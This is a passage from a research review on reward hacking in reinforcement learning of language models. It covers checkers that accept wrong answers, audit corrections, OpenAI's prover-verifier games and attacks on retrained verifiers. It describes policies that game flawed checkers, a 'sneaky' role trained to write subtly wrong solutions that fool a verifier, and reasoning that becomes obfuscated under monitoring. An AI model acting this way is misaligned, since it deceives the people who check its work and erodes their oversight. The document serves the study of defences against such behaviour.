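The left side is the correctness lost when a larger share of accepted responses are false positives, and the right side is the correctness gained when the scorer accepts more responses. For example, if the scorer accepts 70% of responses (A) and 30% of those are false positives (q), then 49% of responses are correct. If A rises to 71% and q rises to 32%, correctness falls to 48.3% even though the reward has improved.

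Whether q rises depends on two pressures, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias and leakage. Hack bias arises because false positives contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so at fixed gradients the pressure in their favour grows as they become more common. Leakage arises when an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones favours false positives even more. Leakage can also work against false positives, strongly enough to outweigh hack bias.

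In the simplest case, a single problem has one correct answer, one false positive and one rejected answer. Training then increases the lead of whichever accepted answer is already more likely. Their simulations of small one-step decision problems gave less clear-cut results. When false positives made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

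### Correcting the policy with audits

A developer who sees only the checker's verdicts can't rule out this kind of failure. Suppose two versions of a task have the same checker, but every accepted answer is correct in one version and some are wrong in the other. Training never uses this difference, so both versions produce the same record of responses, rewards and gradients. Moya and colleagues conclude that no monitor that uses only this record is guaranteed to detect false positives, and that no adjustment based on it is guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. This is a worst-case result, and someone who understands the task may be able to rule out one of the two versions.

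One such adjustment, a KL penalty, limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues bound how much false positives can grow under the penalty, but the bound is loose. If the checker accepts half of the starting policy's responses, the bound guarantees an increase below 10 percentage points only when the penalty weight is at least about 25. At that weight, acceptance raises a response's odds by only 4% at the optimum, so the policy would learn almost nothing.

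Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses to check whether they are really correct. They use the audits to estimate which direction to move the weights to make false positives less likely. Moving the weights that way can also suppress correct answers, because both depend on the same weights. They therefore remove the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient, which leaves total acceptance unchanged to first order, so any probability taken from false positives goes to correct responses. They call this method projected audit correction, and it works only when the correction is strong enough to overcome the pressures that favour false positives.

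They tested it on Qwen2-0.5B, which is the same size as the Countdown policy. The task was to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, but the checker tested only the last two of the answer's twelve digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained it for 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty.

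| Policy | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with correction, every accepted response audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The results were consistent across five random seeds. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of only 72 audits per run. The projection mattered less, since a version without it learned more slowly but finished at 98.4%.

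However, the test made hacking easy because the starting model already copied the hint more often (39.1%) than it solved the task (30.5%). The same was true of the other starting model that Moya and colleagues tried. The experiment therefore confirms that a common false positive can become dominant during training, but it doesn't show what happens to a rare one.

### How a mistake spreads from one problem to another

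A false positive that is rare on each problem may still become more common during training if the checker rewards it on many problems. A language model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on others. Training on problems where the checker rejects that answer has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues define the universality of a false positive as the fraction of problems on which the checker accepts it.

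In GRPO-style training, the push on a wrong answer depends on the pass rate V, the average share of responses that the checker accepts. Each problem where the checker accepts the wrong answer pushes it up with strength 1 − V, and each problem where the checker rejects it pushes it down with strength V. With 64 equally weighted problems and V = 0.5, a wrong answer accepted on 48 of them gets a net push of 48 × 0.5 − 16 × 0.5 = +16, while one accepted on only 16 gets −16. If V rises to 0.9 as the policy improves, even the answer accepted on 48 problems gets 48 × 0.1 − 16 × 0.9 = −9.6. Training can therefore make the same mistake more common early on and less common later.

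In a real network, some problems have more influence than others. A problem has more influence if the model already tends to answer it incorrectly, and if its gradient resembles those of the other problems. When Li and colleagues compared the equal-influence formula with the exact changes in their model, it predicted the direction of change for individual problems no better than chance (53%). A version that used the measured influences was right 70% of the time. The formula describes a real mechanism, but other mechanisms had effects about as large.

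One experiment used a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits. The model had only 100 possible answers, so every probability could be computed exactly. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the total number of errors fixed.

Before training, false positives made up 12.8% of the accepted probability, averaged over problems. When the scorer accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share rose to 16.0% on average, though the ten runs varied so much that this increase could be chance. With a learning rate three times higher, the increase was 60 percentage points and appeared in all ten runs. Sampled GRPO gave a similar contrast.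 At the two highest learning rates, even wrong answers specific to one problem became more common.

To check that shared weights were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the same network. The copies started from identical weights and trained only on their own problem, so what one copy learned could not affect the others. Universality then had almost no effect. Even when the scorer accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, false positives became less common and accuracy reached 95.9%.

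This affects which mistakes are worth fixing. Li and colleagues started with a checker that made both kinds of error and compared two repairs. One removed a single wrong answer shared by 64 problems, and the other removed 64 separate wrong answers. Both removed the same number of problem-answer pairs, so they would look equally good in an ordinary audit. But removing the shared answer left the policy 8 percentage points more accurate than the other repair did, and 38 points more accurate at the higher learning rate. About 6 of those points appeared even in a policy with separate parameters for each problem, so sharing parameters across problems doesn't explain the whole gap.

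Yeung and Ramaswamy suspected that their classifier favoured tidy phrasing. Such a bias would probably affect scores on nearly every problem, but nobody has measured how consistently a learned discriminator of reasoning shows a bias across problems.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Li and colleagues offer universality as a possible explanation for a disagreement in earlier work, where some studies found that errors in the reward did little harm. Several of those studies used random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled a checker that accepts correct solutions at one fixed rate and wrong ones at another. In their model, the expected GRPO advantage of a correct solution exceeds that of a wrong one by

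(acceptance rate for correct − acceptance rate for wrong) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This has the same form as Wen and colleagues' result for sound and unsound reasoning. As long as the difference is positive, errors slow the training down but don't change where it ends.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and added random errors to the test results. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, reversed all the test results for that group of solutions. Reversing a group flips the sign of its advantages, so the expected advantage is 1 − 2p times the true one. At p = 0.2, it has the correct sign but only 60% of its normal size. Up to p = 0.2, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without errors, although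 the confidence interval at p = 0.2 allows a loss of nearly three points. At p = 0.4, performance dropped substantially.

A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, because a wrong program that passes by luck will probably fail the next time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a systematic error as one that depends on the problem and the response. The policy can learn to trigger such errors, so the error rate can climb during training. A frozen discriminator's mistakes are systematic because it gives the same text the same score every time.

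Egashira and colleagues trained two models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened politely and still did the sum, and accuracy improved but levelled off too low. When it was "python", they wrote code and made up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Both words worked on every problem, so the damage doesn't depend only on how widely an exploit works. It also depends on whether the rewarded habit interferes with solving the problem and how common the habit is at the start of training. Rare habits that went with wrong answers tended to die out, as one might expect when the checker scores them no higher than correct answers.

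The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well training went. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were close to the right number on either side. When it accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at first, but training went worse, apparently because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

But systematic errors don't always grow during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with about three tests each, and compared it with the same setup using about a hundred different tests per problem. The smaller test sets accepted the same wrong programs every time. Yet after 400 steps, the model trained on them was only 0.2 percentage points behind on new problems, and false positives had not become more common. They did not become more common in two other small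 models either.

Li and colleagues suggest that the errors in Zhang's experiment did little damage because each was specific to one problem. This explanation only partly fits the results. Based on Li and colleagues' own experiment, such errors should shrink, but Zhang's stayed level in two of the three models.

### What a retrained scorer would change

Moya et al. and Li et al. both study fixed checkers that accept or reject an answer. A discriminator that grades reasoning could be easier to exploit, because it can score a wrong solution above a correct one.

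Retraining the discriminator changes r(x) while the policy learns. In the worked example, the best policy at b = 0.05 was correct 8% of the time. If retraining lowered the score of the plausible wrong solutions from 1.0 to 0.5 and changed no other scores, the best policy at the same weight would be correct more than 99.9% of the time. This retraining requires labels that mark those solutions as wrong, and the next policy may learn to produce another kind of wrong solution that the updated discriminator scores too highly.

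## OpenAI's prover-verifier game

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large experiment at OpenAI in which the discriminator trained on wrong solutions that the policy had written specifically to fool it. The models came from the GPT-4 family and the task was grade-school maths. The main goal was legibility rather than higher accuracy. A legible solution is clear enough for a reader to spot any error. The researchers hoped that if a large model had to convince a much smaller one, people would find its solutions easier to check too.

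### From proofs to written solutions

The paper calls the policy a prover and the discriminator a verifier, terms from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that a claim is true. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a game between two neural networks. In one of its tasks, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign, while the prover always argued that it did. The prover learned to send a pair of coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there and accept only if it found a plus. When the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing spot it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

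Kirchner and colleagues replaced the coordinates with a full written solution, and the verifier judged whether its final answer was right. They aimed for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that on every problem, the policy in its helpful role writes a correct solution and the verifier gives it the full score of 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives a score of 0 to every wrong solution that any policy of the same kind could write. As in an answer check, "correct" refers only to the final answer.

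No real model meets either standard exactly, so in practice the researchers looked for a policy whose solutions were usually correct and which the verifier usually accepted, and for a verifier that rarely accepted wrong solutions from policies with limited training in deception.

### One round of training

The researchers used problems from GSM8K and about 100,000 similar ones they generated with ChatGPT. They split the problems randomly into two halves, one for each model. In the main runs, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth as much compute as pretraining the policy.

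Each round starts with the verifier. For every problem in its half, the researchers sample solutions from the starting policy and from the policies of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones. In the first round, the wrong solutions are just the starting policy's ordinary mistakes. The verifier reads a problem and a solution and outputs a score V, which can be any number. Given a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, the main part of its loss is

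−log σ(V_correct − V_wrong), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The loss is 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. A small extra term keeps the scores centred near zero.

The policy then trains against this verifier, which stays frozen for the rest of the round. The policy is a single language model that plays one of two roles, chosen at random on each attempt. In the helpful role, it is prompted to write a clear and detailed solution. In the sneaky role, it is also prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing the flaw out. The helpful role earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Training uses proximal policy optimisation with a small KL penalty.

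In the next round, solutions from both roles join the verifier's training data, so a trick that fooled the verifier before is now in that data, labeled "wrong". Both models go back to their starting weights, and only the data carries over.

Because of the split, the verifier never scores solutions to problems it trained on. Otherwise it could memorise the answers and compare the policy's answers with them, without learning anything about reasoning. Resetting the weights makes the rounds easier to compare, since the policy starts round 4 with no more training than it had at the start of round 1. It also prevents bad behaviour learned against one verifier from carrying over directly in the policy's weights to the next round.

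### Two ways to reward the roles

Kirchner and colleagues compared two rewards that combine the verifier's score with the answer check. A solution fits its role if it is correct when the prover is helpful or wrong when the prover is sneaky.

The signed relative convincingness reward (SRC) first subtracts the average score of the group of solutions that the policy wrote for the same problem and role. With V′ for the result, the reward is

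V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits its role  
−V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not fit  
−1 if V′ ≤ 0

The correctness-gated convincingness reward (CGC) uses the raw score:

V if the solution fits its role  
−2 if it does not

The value −2 is lower than practically any score the verifier gives. The table applies both rewards to the same four solutions, with invented scores that average 0.5. In real training, each role would have its own group.

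| Solution | V | V′ | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | 2.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, unconvincing | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

CGC puts correctness first. In the helpful role, a correct but unconvincing solution gets 0 and a wrong but fairly convincing one gets −2. SRC reverses this order, giving the correct solution −1 and the wrong one −0.5. The difference matters most in the sneaky role. Under CGC, even a crude wrong solution gets more than any correct one, so the policy can gain reward just by being wrong. Under SRC, a crude wrong solution gets the same −1 as an unconvincing correct one, so the policy gains nothing until it writes something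 the verifier scores as plausible.

SRC trained better than CGC. With CGC, the sneaky role quickly stopped giving right answers but became convincing more slowly, and the verifiers did not steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under CGC the two roles soon settle into different styles. Most of the helpful role's solutions are correct and most of the sneaky role's are wrong, so a verifier can predict the correctness labels by recognising which role's style a solution has, without checking its reasoning. Balancing the numbers of correct and wrong solutions doesn't prevent this.

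They tested the explanation by training a very small classifier to tell helpful from sneaky solutions. With SRC, its AUROC approached 1 by the end of the first round, but throughout the last round it stayed near 0.5, no better than guessing. With CGC, the classifier could easily tell the two apart throughout training. This fits the explanation well but doesn't prove that style caused the failure. The researchers had also tuned the mix of old and new solutions for SRC and reused it for CGC, which may have put CGC at a disadvantage.

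### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues also proved a theorem about the game, assuming that the verifier moves first. The verifier commits to a scoring rule that accounts for the policy's response, which is to write whatever earns the most reward under that rule. If neither side can then do better, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier.

Anil and colleagues had shown that the order in which the players commit to their strategies matters. In their game, the prover always wants the verifier to answer yes. If the prover committed first and sent informative messages, the verifier would use them to reject false claims, so the prover would do better by sending uninformative messages and making the verifier guess. If both players commit at the same time, a useful proof system is an equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium in which the verifier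 ignores the prover.

Theorem 1, which covers written solutions, assumes an idealised verifier that gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1 and minimises its average classification loss over helpful and sneaky solutions. It also assumes that the policy can write any solution to any problem. The policy's reward must be higher for any solution that fits its assigned role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward must increase with the verifier's score. Under these assumptions, completeness and soundness hold if and only if the verifier and the two roles of the policy form a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

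To prove it, first suppose that completeness and soundness hold. Helpful solutions are correct and score 1, which earns the maximum reward. In the sneaky role, all wrong solutions score 0 and so earn the same reward, while a correct solution would earn less. The verifier makes no mistakes and has zero loss. No player can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

Now suppose instead that the players are at an equilibrium. A rule that gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every wrong one has zero loss whatever the policy writes. The verifier moves first and could always choose this rule, so its loss at the equilibrium must also be zero. Three things could still go wrong, and the proof rules out each of them:

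- If a helpful solution were wrong, the policy could earn more by replacing it with a correct one.
- If a helpful solution were correct but scored below 1, the verifier's loss would not be zero.
- If some wrong solution scored above 0, the policy could earn more by using it in the sneaky role. Zero loss means that its current sneaky solution is either wrong with a score of 0 or correct, and both earn less.

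The second half of the proof requires that the verifier have access to a perfect rule. An answer key is such a rule, so the theorem can hold even if the helpful solutions are gibberish followed by the right number. Anil and colleagues describe a similar case, the "trivial verifier", which sees the problem before choosing its rule and picks the right answer. Revealing the problem after the verifier chooses its rule prevents this only if the verifier can't store all the answers in advance.

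The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee legible reasoning, and it doesn't cover the weak verifiers that the method is meant for. In the extreme case, the verifier is so weak that it must give every solution the same score. If half the solutions are correct, the best score under cross-entropy is 0.5. The helpful role writes correct solutions, the sneaky role writes wrong ones, and neither the verifier nor the policy can do better. This is an equilibrium, but it is neither complete nor sound.

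Anil and colleagues' theorem about the original game assumes a proof system in which the verifier never accepts a false claim. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) argue in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that if the verifier may sometimes accept one, being at an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

The actual training departs even further from the theorem. SRC breaks the first condition, since a wrong solution in the helpful role can receive a higher reward than a correct one. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. Their verifier also learns from attacks in previous rounds, whereas the theorem's verifier is chosen to account for the policy's best response to its rule.

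So the case for the method rests on experiments, which suggest that the verifier must be neither too weak nor too strong. With a verifier that had a ten-thousandth of the policy's compute, training became unstable. One solution from such a run contained repeated promises to introduce "useful concepts" and "useful notations", and then gave a character's age in dollars. With a verifier as large as the policy, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a policy can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Another possibility is that a large verifier often works out the answer itself and has less need for clear reasoning. They caution that better settings might have helped at both extremes.

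### Whether people could check the solutions

The main human study compared solutions from the starting policy, from two stages of training on correctness alone, and from the helpful role after each round. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each model. The researchers left out problems on which a model's samples were all correct or all wrong, which were about a third of the problems in each round. They also excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. This left 15,983 judgements.

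When the policy trained on correctness alone, the contractors became slower and less accurate at checking its solutions. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained policy. The decline was largest on problems that the policy couldn't solve reliably, where a human check would be most useful.

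The solutions grew longer because the policy began solving each problem several times over, and later in training they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Judges had only 45 seconds per solution, so extra length alone would have made judging harder, and the results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of obscurity.

Later work suggests that rewarding a model only for right answers often makes its reasoning less useful to other readers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. They removed the answer from the model's reasoning and asked a stronger model to work out the answer from what remained, once with the question and once without. If both attempts gave the same answer, they counted the reasoning as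 sufficient on its own. After training on answers alone, this measure fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. It rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models partial solutions written by 12 open reasoning models and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. More accurate reasoning models tended to write less helpful partial solutions (correlation −0.39). However, the reasoning models differ in many ways besides their training reward. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate, was also the most helpful.

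With the game, by contrast, the contractors in OpenAI's study judged the helpful role's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds, and the helpful role solved more problems. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting policy's, and far more of them were correct.

Longer training may explain part of the gain in accuracy. The researchers ended each round once sneaky wrong solutions scored as high as helpful correct ones, and this took longer as the verifiers improved. They saw similar patterns in other runs with the same number of steps in every round, so longer training probably isn't the whole explanation.

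### How the sneaky solutions changed

Meanwhile, the errors in the sneaky solutions became harder to spot. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The round 1 sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but calculated 5 × 9 as 36. The round 3 solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75, but its arithmetic was correct. A reader has to go back to the problem to catch the second error.

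GPT-4 scores show the same trend. When the researchers had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions, the lowest-rated portion stayed very poor in every round but the average rose, meaning that the errors remained while more of the reasoning around them was sound.

The evidence that people also found the later sneaky solutions harder to judge is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call "potentially flawed". Ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. They caught a comparatively high share of the sneaky errors, but the share fell over the rounds. Practice should have raised it, so fatigue is the more worrying alternative explanation. The paper's abstract reports this fall next to the improvement on helpful solutions, although only the improvement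 comes from the main study.

### The accuracy cost

The helpful role's solutions were easier to check than those of a policy trained on correctness alone, but only about 60% were correct, compared with about 80% for that policy. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. OpenAI describes the game as achieving half of the possible gain over the starting policy.

One likely reason for the legibility tax is that the same text has to both solve the problem and explain the solution. A policy may solve more problems if it can try several approaches and go back over its work, but the resulting text is harder to follow. Sharing one network between the helpful and sneaky roles may add to the tax. The helpful role became less accurate near the end of each round, and the researchers suspect this happened because the sneaky role was trained on the same weights. They also think their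 comparison may overstate the tax, because an earlier version of the correctness-trained policy would have been less accurate but more legible, and they had no principled way to choose when to stop training.

This loss of accuracy may be avoidable. In addition to the usual reward for correct answers, Yu and colleagues rewarded sufficient reasoning and answers that depend on that reasoning. Both properties improved, and accuracy matched that of training on answers alone. But their test doesn't require a solution to contain every step, and the model reading it was strong, so the test doesn't show that a weaker reader could check the work.

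Hammond and Adam-Day tested a version of the game in which the prover helps a verifier check someone else's work. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and GPT-4o could send it messages. The researchers had inserted a subtle bug into half of the programs. After eight rounds of fine-tuning, every version of the game had made the verifier more accurate than training it alone did, by around 11% at best. The best versions let the verifier reply over several turns. But a change to the training method also made the verifier much more accurate on its own, so part of the original advantage may have come from a weak baseline. Others have borrowed the two roles for different tasks. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), for example, uses them for a searcher that supplies evidence to a text generator.

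### Solving and explaining with separate models

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem and training another to turn its work into a legible solution. Kim and Lee did this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026). They first trained a copy of Llama-2-7b-chat on right answers alone to make the solver, then froze it. A second copy became the translator, which rewrites the solver's work. The verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

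The translator also has two roles. The faithful role must keep the solver's answer while making the solution convincing, and the sneaky role must argue convincingly for a wrong answer. The sneaky role's prompt includes the right answer so that it doesn't have to solve the problem first. A translation that breaks the rules of its role gets a reward of −2. The rest of the reward resembles SRC, and both models again return to their starting weights each round.

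Kim and Lee proved a corresponding theorem in which the translator must be faithful to the solver, which no longer has to be correct. Their proof explicitly assumes that a perfect classifier exists, so their theorem has the same gap as the original.

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
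| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. The design nearly guarantees this, because training penalises the faithful role for changing an answer. Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the system's solutions are easier to check, which is the harder question.

Their 22.3% for the original game is also hard to compare with OpenAI's result. Their version kept about 27% of the solver's gain, while OpenAI's kept about half of the gain from training on correctness. Kim and Lee used different models and a different training algorithm, rescaled the verifier's scores, and gave the sneaky role the right answer. They stopped this baseline at round 4, when the sneaky role could no longer match the helpful role's scores, but ran their own method for eight rounds. They say the helpful role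 also had no space to reason before writing its solution, which could be another main cause of the tax. Training a policy with a private scratchpad and a single set of weights would test this, but they haven't tried it.

The separation also forces the faithful role to defend a wrong answer when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. Kim and Lee reverse the sign of the reward in these cases, so the most convincing translations get a penalty. But translations with below-average scores still get −2. In a group of four, the rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer gets no less than about −1.7. The reward therefore still pushes the policy to make wrong answers look somewhat convincing.

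Another reason Kirchner and colleagues wanted a separate translator is that pressure on a chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intent. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues also found this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

Kim and Lee report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but one of their examples suggests that shorter doesn't always mean easier to check. The problem asks for the total number of books a library lent if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. By round 8, the faithful translation listed the 42 books and the step 3 × 42 = 126, then gave the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation had the same two steps but gave 126 as the answer. The two translations differ only in the final number and small details of wording, so a reader has to add 42 and 126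 to know which one is right.

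## How hard the retrained verifiers were to fool

After a verifier was retrained on the solutions that had fooled it, the next policy usually needed more steps to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues measured this by running the training without roles, with only the verifier's score as reward, and recording when the policy collapsed. They also trained separate policies to attack the verifiers from the role-based game.

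### Training on the verifier's score alone

The researchers call the version without roles iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The policy's reward is only the verifier's score V, as in the Countdown runs. Each round continues until the policy's share of right answers, averaged over 80 steps, falls below 20%. They then sample solutions from checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) across the whole run and add equal numbers of right and wrong ones to the next verifier's training data. The answer check still supplies the labels, so the next verifier can learn that the tricks behind the last collapse lead to wrong answers. The number of solutions per problem stays constant, so new solutions replace old ones.

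Kirchner and colleagues tried verifiers with pretraining compute ranging from 1/10,000 of the policy's to the same amount. The policy generally collapsed later in each successive round. Verifiers with between 3/1,000 and 1/100 of the policy's compute gained the most. Up to 1/100, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the policy could train for 8,000 steps without collapsing. Larger verifiers also let the policy reach a higher peak accuracy.

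Verifiers of size 1/1,000 or below improved less, as did the verifier that was the same size as the policy. The 1/1,000 verifier even got worse between some rounds. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers tuned the mix of old and new solutions only at that size.

The 20% threshold is also lenient. In one Countdown run, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.6%, and the classifier would have passed by this standard. So a verifier that "survives" 8,000 steps may still have made the policy much worse.

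Robustness to this kind of training didn't reliably carry over to other attacks. The researchers trained new policies to write wrong solutions that the retrained verifiers at 1/1,000 and 3/1,000 would score highly. These attacks sometimes became harder over the rounds and sometimes didn't.

There is also no good evidence that people found the solutions easier to judge. In the flawed pilot study with ten contractors, the contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds. The solutions came from the end of each round, when the policy had collapsed by design, so they were unlikely to show clear reasoning.

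Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar pattern outside mathematics. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy to follow general instructions, using learned reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Before each retraining, a 7-billion-parameter model labelled the policy's latest responses in place of human judges. In the first round, this model gave negative scores to policies that had moved far from their starting point. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even at that distance. The gains shrank after the third round, though, and some reward hacking remained under every setting they tried.

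They found that restarting the policy from its original weights each round, as Kirchner and colleagues did in the role-based game, was the most robust choice, because policies that continued from an earlier collapse struggled to recover. But keeping all the old data worked better than holding the amount constant, so a growing dataset might have made OpenAI's verifiers more robust, though it would have required more computation.

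### Attacks on the verifiers from the role-based game

In the role-based game, the sneaky role also needed more steps each round to fool the verifier. Kim and Lee saw the same slowdown between the first two rounds of their game with a translator. This doesn't prove that the verifier had improved, because the two roles share weights and training the helpful role may have interfered with the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained attackers that played only the sneaky role.

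The idea of a separate attack goes back to Anil and colleagues, who froze their verifier and gave the prover far more resources. They argued that a verifier's accuracy during training is a poor guide to how hard it is to fool, because it may have learned to spot a "tell", an incidental feature of the prover's messages that goes with wrong answers. A prover that keeps training against the frozen verifier can drop the tell. In their image task, at least 99% of the claims that the verifier accepted under attack were true, compared with 0% for a verifier trained with a cooperative prover.

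Kirchner and colleagues used three rewards for their attackers:

- SRC, the reward from the original training, shows whether the slowdown persists once the roles no longer share weights.
- CGC, which penalises every right answer, shows whether robustness extends to a reward that played no part in training the verifier.
- The goodharting reward, the verifier's score alone, tests for ordinary reward hacking.

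An SRC or CGC attack counted as successful once 95% of the attacker's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored, on average, as high as the helpful role's correct solutions from the same round. A goodharting attack counted as successful once accuracy fell below 20%.

The round 0 verifier had not yet been retrained. Attackers generally needed more steps to fool verifiers from later rounds. From round 1 on, none of the three attacks fooled a verifier with 1/100 of the policy's compute within 8,000 steps. Against a verifier with 1/1,000 of the policy's compute, the SRC and goodharting attacks kept working until round 4.

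The result at 1/100 is the more convincing of the two. The researchers chose the mix of old and new solutions by checking whether robustness rose over the rounds at 1/1,000, so they selected for some improvement at that size. They then reused the mix at 1/100 without further tuning. However, the solutions in the main human study came from a policy trained against verifiers at 1/1,000, so the best evidence for robustness and the best evidence for legibility come from different verifiers.

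### Choosing between equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

Kirchner and colleagues also tested the verifiers with a version of best-of-n in which they gave the verifier n/2 correct and n/2 wrong solutions to the same problem and checked whether the one it scored highest was correct. Random choice succeeds half the time. They fixed the split because in ordinary best-of-n, a better policy raises the result even if the verifier hasn't improved, since more of the candidates are correct. They sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem from each round's helpful role and used only problems with enough solutions of both kinds.

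A large n makes this a test of the verifier's worst mistakes. If 1% of wrong solutions score higher than any correct one, then with n = 2, where one candidate is wrong, there is a 1% chance that the candidates include such a solution. With n = 200, where 100 candidates are wrong, the chance is 63%.

The success rate rose over the rounds, and it also rose in iterative goodharting with a verifier at 3/1,000. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round's policy, so both models changed between measurements. The verifier may have become more discerning, the helpful role's solutions may have become easier to judge, or both. Running every verifier on one fixed set of solutions would separate these effects. The test was also weaker than a deliberate attack because the wrong solutions were failed attempts by the helpful role.

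### How the verifier's size matters

| Verifier's compute, relative to the policy's | Role-based game | Iterative goodharting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak policies | Smaller gain |
| 1/1,000 | Two attacks worked until round 4 | Smaller gain, some backsliding |
| 1/100 | No attack worked after round 0 | Among the largest gains |
| Equal | No gain in robustness | Smaller gain |

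Between 1/1,000 and about 1/60, the role-based game developed in much the same way. The failures came at the extremes.

A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions. If it can't multiply 5 by 9, it can learn from labels which phrases tend to appear beside wrong answers, but not that 36 is the wrong product. The next policy can then fool it just by changing its phrasing. Kim and Lee also saw little improvement in legibility when they tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion.

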